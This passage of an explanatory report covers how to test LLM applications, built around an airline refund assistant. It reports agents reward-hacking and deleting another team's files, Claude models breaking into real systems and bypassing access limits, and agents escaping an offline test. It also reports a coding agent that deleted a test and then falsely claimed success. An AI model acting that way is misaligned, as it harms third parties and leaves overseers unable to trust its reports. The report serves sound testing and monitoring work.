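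NVIDIA compared AutoFA, which is still a research preview, with an agent that wrote its detectors in a single attempt, using 4,110 failures by the Nemotron model. AutoFA produced 31 failure modes that met NVIDIA's quality standard, and the other agent produced one. NVIDIA chose both the data and the judges. Barlark adds that reviewers found AutoFA's claims matched the model's behaviour in 78% to 90% of cases, compared with 60% to 69% for the other agent, but that the two tied at 0.75 when NVIDIA pooled the four benchmarks.

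### How much of this was unknown?

These tools can only find failures that the question-writing model writes questions about. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of the questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 6 groups, and 56% of those written by Llama 3.3 70B, in 11 groups. A weaker model may also write more faulty questions, which could account for some of that difference.

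GPT-5.2's failures fell into ten groups when either Claude or Llama wrote the questions, but into only five in the comparison of OpenAI models, where GPT-5.2 apparently wrote the questions itself. The experiments may have differed in other ways, but a model might be poor at imagining its own mistakes, so it makes sense to have models from more than one company write the questions.

The starting material also affects which failures the search finds. ProbeLLM began with public benchmarks, so it was unlikely to generate questions about baggage or refunds. Huang and colleagues point out that users can supply their own starting questions and tools, so an airline could start from its old customer emails. They also note that macro moves deliberately lead away from subjects already covered. But a subject that is new to the search may still be an obvious one, and there are situations the model would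 never generate.

It is also hard to know whether the failures in a group share a cause. One of GPT-5.2's groups was about "hyperfine splitting", a topic in spectroscopy, but the topic doesn't explain the mistakes. The embeddings include the question as well as the error, so failures can be grouped together just because they are on the same subject. This also weakens the comparison with fixed benchmarks. ProbeLLM deliberately looks for new topics, so its groups might differ from the benchmarks' groups even if the model was making the same mistakes.

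Huang and colleagues tested the groups by showing people four failures from one group and one from another. People picked out the odd one 93% of the time. That is good evidence that the groups are coherent, but people could often find the odd one by topic alone, for example when four questions were about databases and one was about chemistry. For the five models with published figures, the clustering program left 32% to 51% of failures ungrouped. These could be one-off mistakes or the first examples of a rare and important kind of failure.

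Failure labels from a single model need particular care. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 assigned every label, including those for 195 transcripts it had written itself. Its instructions attributed these transcripts to another model. The paper acknowledges the problem of self-inspection. Using a second model and a few human readers would make such labels more convincing.

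Grouping can still reveal differences that a fixed taxonomy misses. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" split into groups with different purposes, such as practical planning and fictional role play. A developer would probably want to handle these groups differently.

None of these searches measures how often customers will encounter a failure. ProbeLLM's 90% is the failure rate on questions that the program chose because similar ones had already produced failures. Bloom measures frequency more directly, but only in scenarios that a model designed to bring out the behaviour. A dramatic Petri transcript might show something that happens in one conversation in ten or one in a million. When it released Petri, Anthropic argued that even rough measurements help researchers decide what to investigate first. That seems fair as long as nobody reads the scores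 as rates of real harm.

A single transcript is also weak evidence about the cause of a failure. Assunção (2026) found in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* that the same coding model often solves a problem on one run and fails on another. Programs that read a partial transcript to predict failure scored about 0.62, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple measure of how hard other models found the problem scored 0.92 without using the transcript.

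Some failures, like a double refund, may not appear in the transcript. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) identified 45 failure patterns in AI research agents. It also found that a judge that could inspect the agents' files and other output had recall 17.2 points higher than a simpler model judge.

The published searches seem best at finding new examples and causes of familiar problems. Testers already knew that models give wrong answers, for example, but few would have guessed that the chart-reading habit was a reason. Most of these finds are closer to what Yu and colleagues call known unknowns than to unknown unknowns. Yu and colleagues accept that nobody can list every possible failure, but they argue that open-ended exploration can still reveal risks that ordinary tests miss.

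### From a find to a regression test

Suppose an automated search suggests that the airline's assistant invents a deadline whenever the policy doesn't give one. The airline should check the policy, read the full transcript and repeat the conversation several times before adding this to its test suite.

The next step is to test the suspected cause. *ProbeAgent* creates new tasks that keep the condition thought to cause the failure and change everything else. The airline could ask about lost property, seat upgrades and unaccompanied children, using only questions for which the policy gives no deadline. It should also include similar questions for which the policy gives one. If the assistant invents deadlines only when the policy gives none, the explanation is probably right. If it fails only on refund questions, the problem is narrower than the airline suspected.

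The airline can then report the confirmed failure to a catalogue such as AVID. The report should describe both the symptom and the suspected cause, and include the successful cases so that other developers can see the limits of the failure.

The airline can also add the same questions to its regression tests. NVIDIA (2026) recommends a similar process for agents already in use, in which developers turn evidence from deployment into a ranked list of problems and custom tests. An AutoFA-style detector can check each new set of transcripts for the same pattern, though the airline should test the detector's accuracy first, as with any grader.

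If the airline also trains a model on the failures, it should keep some of the questions out of the training data. Huang and colleagues found that training on a mix of failures found by ProbeLLM and correctly answered questions improved results on error-prone questions, and most of the benefit came from the first 150 to 200 examples. Performance on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same. New questions about other gaps in the airline's policy would be a good test of the repair, because the assistant could learn that there is no deadline for lost property and still invent one for seat upgrades.

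## Testing the whole application before release

Most of the airline's tests so far check what the assistant writes. Customers use the complete application, but the model's published scores come from tests run without the airline's instructions, policy pages, filters, memory or refund tool. Each of these parts can prevent some failures and cause others.

| Part | A failure it can remove | A failure it can add |
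|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The model answers from general knowledge instead of the policy | "Be generous to families" conflicts with "follow the policy" |
| Retrieved pages | The model quotes last year's refund deadline | A partner's page contains a hidden instruction |
| Filters | A reply reveals a passport number | The filter blocks the question about packing kitchen knives |
| Memory | The customer has to repeat her booking details | An attacker's instruction affects later conversations |
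| Tools | The model guesses whether a flight is late | The assistant refunds a customer twice |
| A new model version | An old mistake disappears | Replies arrive in a new format that the refund program misreads |

The airline can't calculate the combined effect from separate scores. Suppose a public test shows that a model obeys hidden instructions on 10% of altered pages, and the airline adds a filter that catches 80% of such text. The assistant would then obey hidden instructions on 2% of altered pages, but only if the filter missed pages at random. The filter may tend to miss text that reads like ordinary refund terms, and the model may also be more likely to obey that text.

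### Fifteen application failures

Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, sorts fifteen failures by where in an application they arise.

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Invented facts, self-contradiction, plans that stall or loop, overconfidence, ignoring the task's limits |
| Input and context | Ambiguous requests, prompt injection, lost conversation history, unfamiliar subjects, conflicting instructions |
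| System and operation | Wrong tool calls, failures of outside tools, breakdowns between agents, broken business rules, cost savings that reduce accuracy |

Prompt suites cover invented facts and prompt injection fairly well, but they seldom reach failures that need a long conversation or a working tool. An assistant that keeps looking up the same booking never gives a wrong answer, so the failure shows up only as a timeout. Lost history is just as easy to miss. A passenger might mention in her first message that her son uses a wheelchair, and forty messages later the application may have dropped that message to make room for newer ones. A tester can check for this by stating a fact early in a scripted conversation and asking about it after 10, 20 and 40 messages.

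Wrong tool calls range from requests for a tool that doesn't exist to requests that look valid but do the wrong thing. If the assistant enters 120 for a $120 refund and the payment system counts in cents, the customer gets $1.20. No software reports an error, and the assistant's reply looks correct.

Vinay treats changes over time as an operational problem and distinguishes several kinds. In version drift, a stable process starts to behave differently because the provider has updated the model. In data drift, the model stays the same but customers' messages change, as they would during a strike. The airline's regular regression scans can catch version drift. Data drift is harder to test for because the new messages don't exist yet.

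The taxonomy comes from published research and includes no new experiments, so it doesn't show how common each failure is. Some categories also overlap. For example, a double refund after a timeout could count as a failure of an outside tool or as a wrong tool call. The taxonomy still works as a checklist, much like the list of capabilities that helped people find more bugs with CheckList.

### Singapore's Starter Kit

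A developer who wants a full procedure can follow the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It draws partly on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which more than 30 companies took part in tests of real applications. The guide focuses on applications that produce text, such as chatbots and summarising tools.

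The tester chooses the relevant risks and sets limits, runs the tests, and compares the results with the limits. For each of the five risks the guide covers, the tester first checks the output of the whole application and then examines its components. The airline examples here are illustrations.

| Risk | Output test at the airline | Components to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Ask about refunds, and about subjects outside the airline's business | The policy search |
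| Bias in decision making | Change the passenger's name and compare the decisions | The model, instructions and input filters |
| Undesirable content | Ask for abusive or illegal material, and check that harmless requests get answers | Filters and instructions |
| Data leakage | Ask for another passenger's booking | Filters and instructions |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Attack through the chat window and through a fetched page | Filters and instructions |

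Some risks deserve more testing than others. IMDA would test an application more heavily if it serves the public, connects to other systems, accepts open-ended questions or acts without human review. All four apply to the airline's assistant.

The developer sets the limits before testing, so that nobody is tempted to move them after a disappointing result. Some limits are "hard gates", where even rare failures are unacceptable. For illegal content or advice on self-harm, for example, the limit on a benchmark test is zero failures. For other risks, the developer can compare the application with human staff, its previous version, or the model it is built on. The developer may relax a limit after testing, but only for a good reason, such as a new safeguard later in the process.

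Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, shows how the two kinds of limit work together. It has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, so an application could give 80 unsafe responses to the full set and still pass. But a single response that misleads citizens on a high-stakes subject needs investigation, whatever the overall score.

Output tests come first because they are closest to what a customer sees. Component tests then help locate the cause of a failure. A tester can run one component by itself, or remove it and see how the whole application changes. IMDA recommends component tests even when the output results are good, because a correct answer can hide a fault. For example, an airline's assistant might state the right refund deadline even though its policy search fetched the baggage rules. The model may have learned the deadline in training,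 in which case its answer will be wrong when the airline changes its policy.

A sound test needs suitable prompts, a measure and a grader. The prompts should resemble real use, including messages from confused or hostile customers. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more for higher risks. It also advises repeating tests and recording the worst run as well as the average. People need to check automated graders, especially where mistakes would be serious.

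For long answers, the guide recommends splitting each reply into separate claims and calculating two measures:

precision = accurate claims in the reply / all claims in the reply

completeness = accurate claims in the reply / all claims in the expected answer

Suppose a full answer to a question about a refund would make eight claims. A reply that makes five claims, four of them accurate, has a precision of 80% and a completeness of 50%. IMDA notes that precision might matter more for a question-answering tool, because users can ask again if an answer is incomplete. Putting precision first could be a mistake for refunds, because a passenger who learns that she qualifies for a bereavement fare, but not that she must apply before travelling, has no reason to ask another question.

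### Project Moonshot and the assurance pilot

Project Moonshot is a free toolkit from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation that runs benchmarks and red teaming on models and applications. It pairs each set of prompts with a measure and a grader. For MLCommons' AILuminate prompts, the developers chose the classifier LlamaGuard-2-8B because it missed fewer unacceptable replies than the alternatives they considered. To count refusals instead, a tester can use a model judge with different instructions.

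In January 2026 the toolkit didn't yet cover everything in the guide, and several of its planned benchmarks on Singapore-specific facts, laws and harmful content were still in development. The guide recommends no standard benchmark for data leakage or bias in decisions, because those tests depend on what data an application holds and what it decides. *Open-source Safety Testing Benchmarks and Tools* (2025), from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, likewise notes that few of the 817 questions in the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA are relevant to any one application, because they cover 38 categories. The airline could use Moonshot to test for general harmful content but would have to add its own prompts about refunds.

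In one of the pilot's cases, the testing firm Prism Eval tested AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot, which answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. The airport and the testers first turned broad worries about safety and public trust into six categories, including misinformation, social engineering and illegal goods. Prism Eval then attacked the chatbot with an adaptive tool that rewrote its prompts according to how unsafe or misleading the replies were. IMDA reports that this kind of search can find unusual cases that people would struggle to write by hand, and recommends adding more attacks specific to the setting.

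The firm Resaro tested a search assistant for Singapore Airlines under a separate IMDA programme, combining several measures of factual accuracy with reviews by subject experts. Neither project covered assistants that pay out money, which need a different kind of test.

### Scenarios for agents

A test of an agent usually has four parts: a simulated environment, a task, a temptation or obstacle, and a check of what the agent did. The airline could build a copy of its booking system with a fictional customer who is owed a $450 refund. The assistant's instructions require an employee's approval for refunds above $200. In the test, the approval service returns an error.

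The assistant should tell the customer about the delay and pass the case to an employee. It might instead send three refunds of $150, or falsely claim that an employee approved the refund. The grader should read the payment records, since the reply may look fine even when the assistant has misbehaved. It should also count an attempt blocked by another safeguard as a failure, because the attempt shows what the assistant would do without that safeguard. The airline also needs a second version of the test in which the approval service works, or an assistant that never pays anyone would pass.

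Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its assigned task. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the tool Petri used language models to simulate the entire environment, so no action could affect a real system. The testers also turned off the filters that normally block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt. The airline should run its scenarios without filters to measure the assistant's behaviour, and again with them to measure the protection that customers will have.

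These tests are hard to grade when the agent can break the rules in ways nobody predicted. NIST used an automated tool to search old evaluation records for cheating and had people confirm each case the tool reported as successful, but warns that the tool may have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by planting shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent takes one. The airline could plant a fake override code, supposedly for managers, in a document the assistant reads. Any use of the code would appear in the log, so no judge would have to interpret it. The planted code wouldn't reveal shortcuts that the airline hadn't thought of.

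### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates

An airline choosing a model can start with published scenario tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. It scores 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

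According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios take place in 11 environments, and the testers repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

| Model or group | Cheating rate |
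|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is too large to be chance. Small differences mean less, since the plausible values for Claude Opus 5.5 alone run from 1.2% to 7.8%. Quite different models can also have the same average. A model that cheats every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, as does one that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The first might be safe for an airline if the bad scenario involves deleting shared files. Faisal reports that results are available for each environment, so a developer can check those closest to its own application.

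A low cheating rate doesn't imply resistance to attack. The newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did badly, at 94.3% for 15 attempts, which is presumably the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 17%. An assistant that reads partner pages all day may need injection resistance more than a record-low cheating rate.

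Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't rerun the tests. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to the developers it ranks.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These rates aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's because the two organisations used different tasks. AISI's definition covers any shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, whereas Gray Swan's scenarios include many ordinary jobs. The difference between 12.6%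 for version 5.6 of OpenAI's Sol model in AISI's tests and 1.1% for version 6.2 in Gray Swan's therefore doesn't measure how much OpenAI reduced cheating, though the newer model may well be better.

None of these figures comes from the airline's application. They can help it choose two or three models to try in the approval scenario.

### Tests that reach real systems

Agent tests can harm people outside the company that runs them. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described several cases in which Claude models acted on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-reading tool. Some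 of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reported that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact.

In four earlier and more serious cases, Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these cases were hard to find. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other cases as severe.

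In another test, AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, a normal practice that it has since ended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. A closed environment can fail too. Faisal describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from an offline test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face.

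The airline's tests are less dangerous because nobody asks the assistant to break into anything. But an assistant with a web tool could still submit a false claim on a partner hotel's site. The airline should keep copies of partner pages on its own test server, use fake customer accounts, and replace the refund and email tools with versions that only record what the assistant tried to do. Telling the assistant that it is offline doesn't disconnect it, so the airline should also block outside connections at the network level and read the network's logs after each run.

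Simulated copies of the payment service may lack the real one's delays and odd error messages. Once the simulated tests look good, a small trial with the real service can test some of what the copies missed, with employees acting as customers and receiving refunds of a few dollars on company cards.

### Failures that appear only under load

An output filter can pass every test in which prompts arrive one at a time and still fail under heavy traffic. For example, if a storm cancels hundreds of flights, messages to the assistant might rise to 400 a minute, when the filter that checks each reply for personal data and invented amounts can handle only 100. If the developers programmed the application to send a reply whenever the filter takes too long, about 300 of every 400 replies would go out unchecked.

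Other parts can fail in the same conditions. Vinay warns that when money or time is tight, an application may cut off part of the conversation, switch to a weaker model or reuse stored answers without setting off an alert. If two passengers ask "Can I get a refund?" and the application reuses the first answer, the second passenger may get the rules for the first passenger's fare. Timeouts also become more common in heavy traffic, which raises the risk of double refunds.

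To find these failures, the airline can send its 600 refund prompts at the highest rate it expects, then at twice that rate, and compare the results with a slow run. It should count the filter's verdicts as well as the replies. If 600 replies went out and the filter recorded 540 verdicts, 60 replies were unchecked, even if all 60 were correct. The usual fix is to hold each reply until the filter has finished, and to send the customer to staff if the filter takes too long. That will create queues on a stormy day, so the airline should test the queues too.

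### A release plan for the airline

The airline can now match each failure to a catalogue entry, a test and a limit. The percentages are examples, and another airline might reasonably choose others.

| Failure and catalogue entry | Test before release | Result that blocks release | What is left to monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented refund rule (AI Risk Repository 3.1) | The 600 refund prompts, with people reading flagged replies | A false rule in more than 1% of replies | Questions that nobody thought to test |
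| Hidden instruction (ATLAS AML.T0051.001, OWASP prompt injection) | Altered copies of partner pages, with static and adaptive attacks | Any payment to the attacker | New attacks and changes to partner pages |
| Double refund (AI Risk Repository 7.3) | Timeouts before, during and after a payment | Any duplicate payment | Unusual delays at the payment service |
| Refund without approval (OWASP excessive agency) | The scenario with the broken approval service | Any unapproved payment above the limit | Small refunds spread over many days or accounts |
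| Another passenger's data (OWASP sensitive information disclosure) | Requests from fictional relatives and colleagues | Any booking detail revealed | Details collected slowly over many conversations |
| Needless refusal (outside the attack catalogues) | Harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones | More than 5% refused, or more than in the previous version | Customers who give up without complaining |
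| Unchecked reply under load (outside the attack catalogues) | The refund prompts at peak traffic and at twice that rate | Any reply without a filter verdict | Traffic above the tested rate |

The limits of zero mostly apply to actions that ordinary software can prevent. A refund tool can always reject a repeated request or an unapproved amount, whatever the model does. Developers can't get the same guarantee for the wording of a reply, so a limit of zero invented rules would probably mean never releasing the assistant. An airline that considers even a 1% rate of invented rules too high could have the assistant answer questions about money by quoting the policy page.

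The results should include attempts that a safeguard stops. If the assistant tries to pay an attacker in 3 of 500 conversations and the refund ceiling blocks all three, the assistant meets the limit in the table. But anyone who later considers raising the ceiling will need to know about those three attempts.

The order of the tests affects their cost. The airline can test the refund tool first, without the model, by sending it duplicate and oversized requests. If the tool fails, the airline has little reason to pay for thousands of conversations. The prompt suites come next, followed by the agent scenarios, the load test and the small trial with employees. The model version, instructions, policy pages and filter settings should stay fixed throughout. If any of them changes, the airline has to rerun the tests that the change could affect.

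Someone outside the development team should have the authority to stop the release. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts.

### Monitoring after release

Real use can reveal how often an agent misreports its own work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found serious exaggeration of success in about 2% of them and serious attempts to evade monitoring in a similar share. One agent deleted a test that it couldn't convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. These rates don't carry over to airlines, but an airline could run the same kind of check. Every evening, a program could compare each message that promises a refund with the payment records and list the ones that don't match.

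*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes cases in which agents exceeded their authority and deceived users. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. This conclusion is encouraging but partly circular, because an agent that erased the evidence would be less likely to appear in the collection. The airline should store its logs where the assistant has no permission to change them.

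The logs also need to record the model version, the instructions, the pages that the search fetched and every tool call, so that someone can reconstruct a conversation. If the logs omit the fetched pages and the partner hotel then changes its website, an employee investigating a strange refund may be unable to tell whether the assistant misread the refund terms or followed a hidden instruction.

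## What a clean test run does and does not show

Suppose the airline's assistant passes every test in the release plan. It doesn't invent refund rules, pay attackers or refund anyone twice. That is good news, but customers will soon send far more messages than the testers did, and many will be unlike anything in the tests.

### Three meanings of coverage

A developer who says that a test suite has good coverage could mean any of three things.

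| Meaning | How to measure it | The airline's release plan |
|---|---|---|
| Listed failure modes tested | The share of failure modes on a chosen list that have at least one test | Seven out of seven |
| Inputs tried | The share of possible inputs that the suite sends | Close to zero |
| Real use represented | The share of real conversations that resemble some test | Perhaps 30%, if most customers ask about seats, delays and baggage |

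Coverage of listed failure modes is the easiest measure to raise, because one test per entry is enough for a perfect score. The airline also chose which failure modes to list, and the catalogues it drew from have gaps.

No suite can come close to covering all possible inputs. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) builds test prompts by combining 875 harmful requests with 397 ways of making a request harder to refuse, such as a role-play story. There are about 10 million ways to pick three of the 397. Applying each combination to each request gives about 9 billion prompts, so a suite of a million would cover about 0.01% of them. This matters less if the model responds similarly to similar inputs, as testers who use pairwise selection hope.

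The airline could estimate how well the tests represent real use by picking 500 old customer messages at random and counting how many have a close match in the suite. A suite built only from old conversations would represent real use well, but it might contain no attacks or payment timeouts, and so miss most of the listed failures.

How much a failure rate matters also depends on how often the situation arises in real use. If the assistant gets 2% of bereavement questions wrong and one customer in 1,000 asks such a question, the airline can expect 20 wrong answers in a million conversations. If one in 100 asks, it can expect 200. Yu and colleagues found that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in estimated risk when the estimate includes how often each situation arises. They recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, because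 it describes only the prompts in the test. Of the safety benchmarks they reviewed, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass rates.

### No failures in a thousand trials

Even a perfectly representative test has a limit that comes from its size. Suppose each conversation has the same chance *p* of a failure, whatever happens in the others. The chance that *n* conversations all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, a tester can set this chance to 5%:

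(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After a test run that finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the true rate above which fewer than one run in 20 would find none.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million conversations |
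|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not a prediction of it. After 1,000 clean trials, the true rate could be zero, but it could also be 0.1%. An assistant with a 0.1% failure rate would pass all 1,000 trials 37% of the time, and it would fail about 1,000 times in a million conversations. If the grader misses some failures, the bound is higher.

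The same arithmetic applies to developers' published results. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. That is a large improvement, but how much the 0% shows depends on the number of runs. A clean result from 50 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, while one from 5,000 runs would lower that limit to about 0.06%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution, added a few days after publication: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

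### Prompts that resemble each other

The 3/*n* bound assumes independent trials, but prompts from the same template tend to pass or fail together. If the assistant misreads "non-refundable fare", it may fail on every prompt that contains that phrase, so twenty such prompts may be little more informative than one.

Statisticians correct for this by calculating how many independent trials the related ones are worth:

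effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. A correlation of 0 means one result doesn't help predict the others, and a correlation of 1 means all the prompts from a template pass or fail together.

Suppose a suite has 1,000 prompts, 20 from each of 50 templates, with a correlation of 0.5 within each template. The effective number of independent prompts is 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 95. The upper bound after a clean run is then 3/95, or about 3%, roughly ten times the bound for 1,000 independent prompts. With two prompts from each of 500 templates, the same total would be equivalent to 667 independent prompts, giving a bound of about 0.45%. The airline would therefore learn more by writing new templates than by adding fares to the old ones.

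The 600 refund prompts use only five phrasings. If results within a phrasing had a correlation of 0.5, the 600 prompts would provide only as much information as about ten independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate would exceed 25%. The real correlation is probably much lower, because the prompts also differ in fare and situation. If it were 0.05, the prompts would be equivalent to 86 independent ones and the bound would be 3.5%.

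A clean run can't show whether failures are correlated, because there are no failures to compare. The airline could check whether failures by an earlier version of the assistant cluster in a few templates. Sending each prompt five times creates the same problem, since 200 prompts with five replies each are not 1,000 independent trials.

A single clean result on one wording of a request is weak evidence about other wordings. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Some rewordings changed the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4, an open Microsoft model, had an estimated chance of 5 in a trillion for the original request and 1.5 in 1,000 for a rewording with the same meaning.

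### An attacker who keeps trying

A failure rate that seems low for one conversation can be high for a determined attacker. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, someone who tries 1,000 times will succeed at least once with this probability:

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The airline's 1,000 clean trials can't rule out a weakness that an attacker would almost certainly find in another 1,000 attempts.

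Angell and colleagues measured the effect on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. For each request, they first took one answer, with the model always choosing the most likely next piece of text, and then sampled 10,000 answers with ordinary random variation.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
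| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A developer who took one answer per request would have rated Phi-4 only slightly safer than Llama-3.1-8B. After 10,000 answers, the difference was large.

An automated judge graded these replies, so false alarms could account for part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of the requests would get at least one false alarm. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests the judge's error rate was well below one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's replies. The models are also small open ones, and a current commercial model may refuse more consistently.

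The airline can reduce the risk by limiting attempts. At a 0.3% success rate, a customer who gets ten tries before an employee reviews the account has a 3% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit should apply to the payment card as well as the account, because an attacker can open new accounts.

### Kinds of failure seen only once

When a test run does find failures, the rare ones can help a tester estimate how much it missed. Suppose the airline tests 2,000 conversations and sorts the failures into kinds. Some kinds appear many times, but 14 of them appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds seen once by the number of tests:

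14 / 2,000 = 0.7%

This estimates the chance that the next conversation will contain a kind of failure the tests haven't found. About 7,000 in a million similar conversations would contain such a failure.

This works because each of the 2,000 conversations can be treated as a new one and compared with the other 1,999. Fourteen of them contain a kind of failure that appears in none of the others, so new conversations should contain unseen kinds of failure at about the same rate.

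Ecologists use the method to estimate how many animals in a forest belong to species they haven't found. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. Each input counts as an animal, and each path the program takes through its code counts as a species.

In Böhme's example, the fuzzer AFL tested a library that reads image files.

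| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Time since the last new path | About 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

A crash would have counted as a new path, so the estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is also an upper estimate of the chance that it crashes the program. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends the same calculation when a testing campaign has found no errors.

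The time since the last discovery was misleading. New paths had become much rarer by the second day, although AFL happened to find one just before the 24-hour mark. The airline's testers likewise shouldn't decide whether to stop based only on how recently they found a new failure.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many kinds remain unseen. It squares the number of kinds seen once and divides by twice the number of kinds seen twice. If the airline had seen 14 kinds of failure once and seven kinds twice, the estimate would be 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 kinds still to find. Such estimates are rough. After 12 hours, Böhme's figures implied a total of about 6,370 paths. After a week and 973 million inputs, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408.

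AFL chooses inputs based partly on what it has already found, which violates the usual assumption that samples are independent. Böhme fuzzed six programs and found the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as AFL generated more inputs. But the estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. For the airline, they would apply only to conversations like those in the test.

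Conversations add a difficulty that Böhme didn't face. Software can identify a path through a program exactly, but a person has to decide whether a wrong deadline for theft claims and one for illness claims are the same kind of failure. If the airline merged its 14 one-off failures into a few broad groups, no group would have exactly one failure, and the estimate would drop to zero even though the assistant hadn't changed. Before they see the results, testers should therefore write down how they will sort failures.

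The estimate also needs a margin of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate that holds whatever the mix of common and rare kinds. With *N* tests and 95% confidence, the error is at most:

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / *N*)

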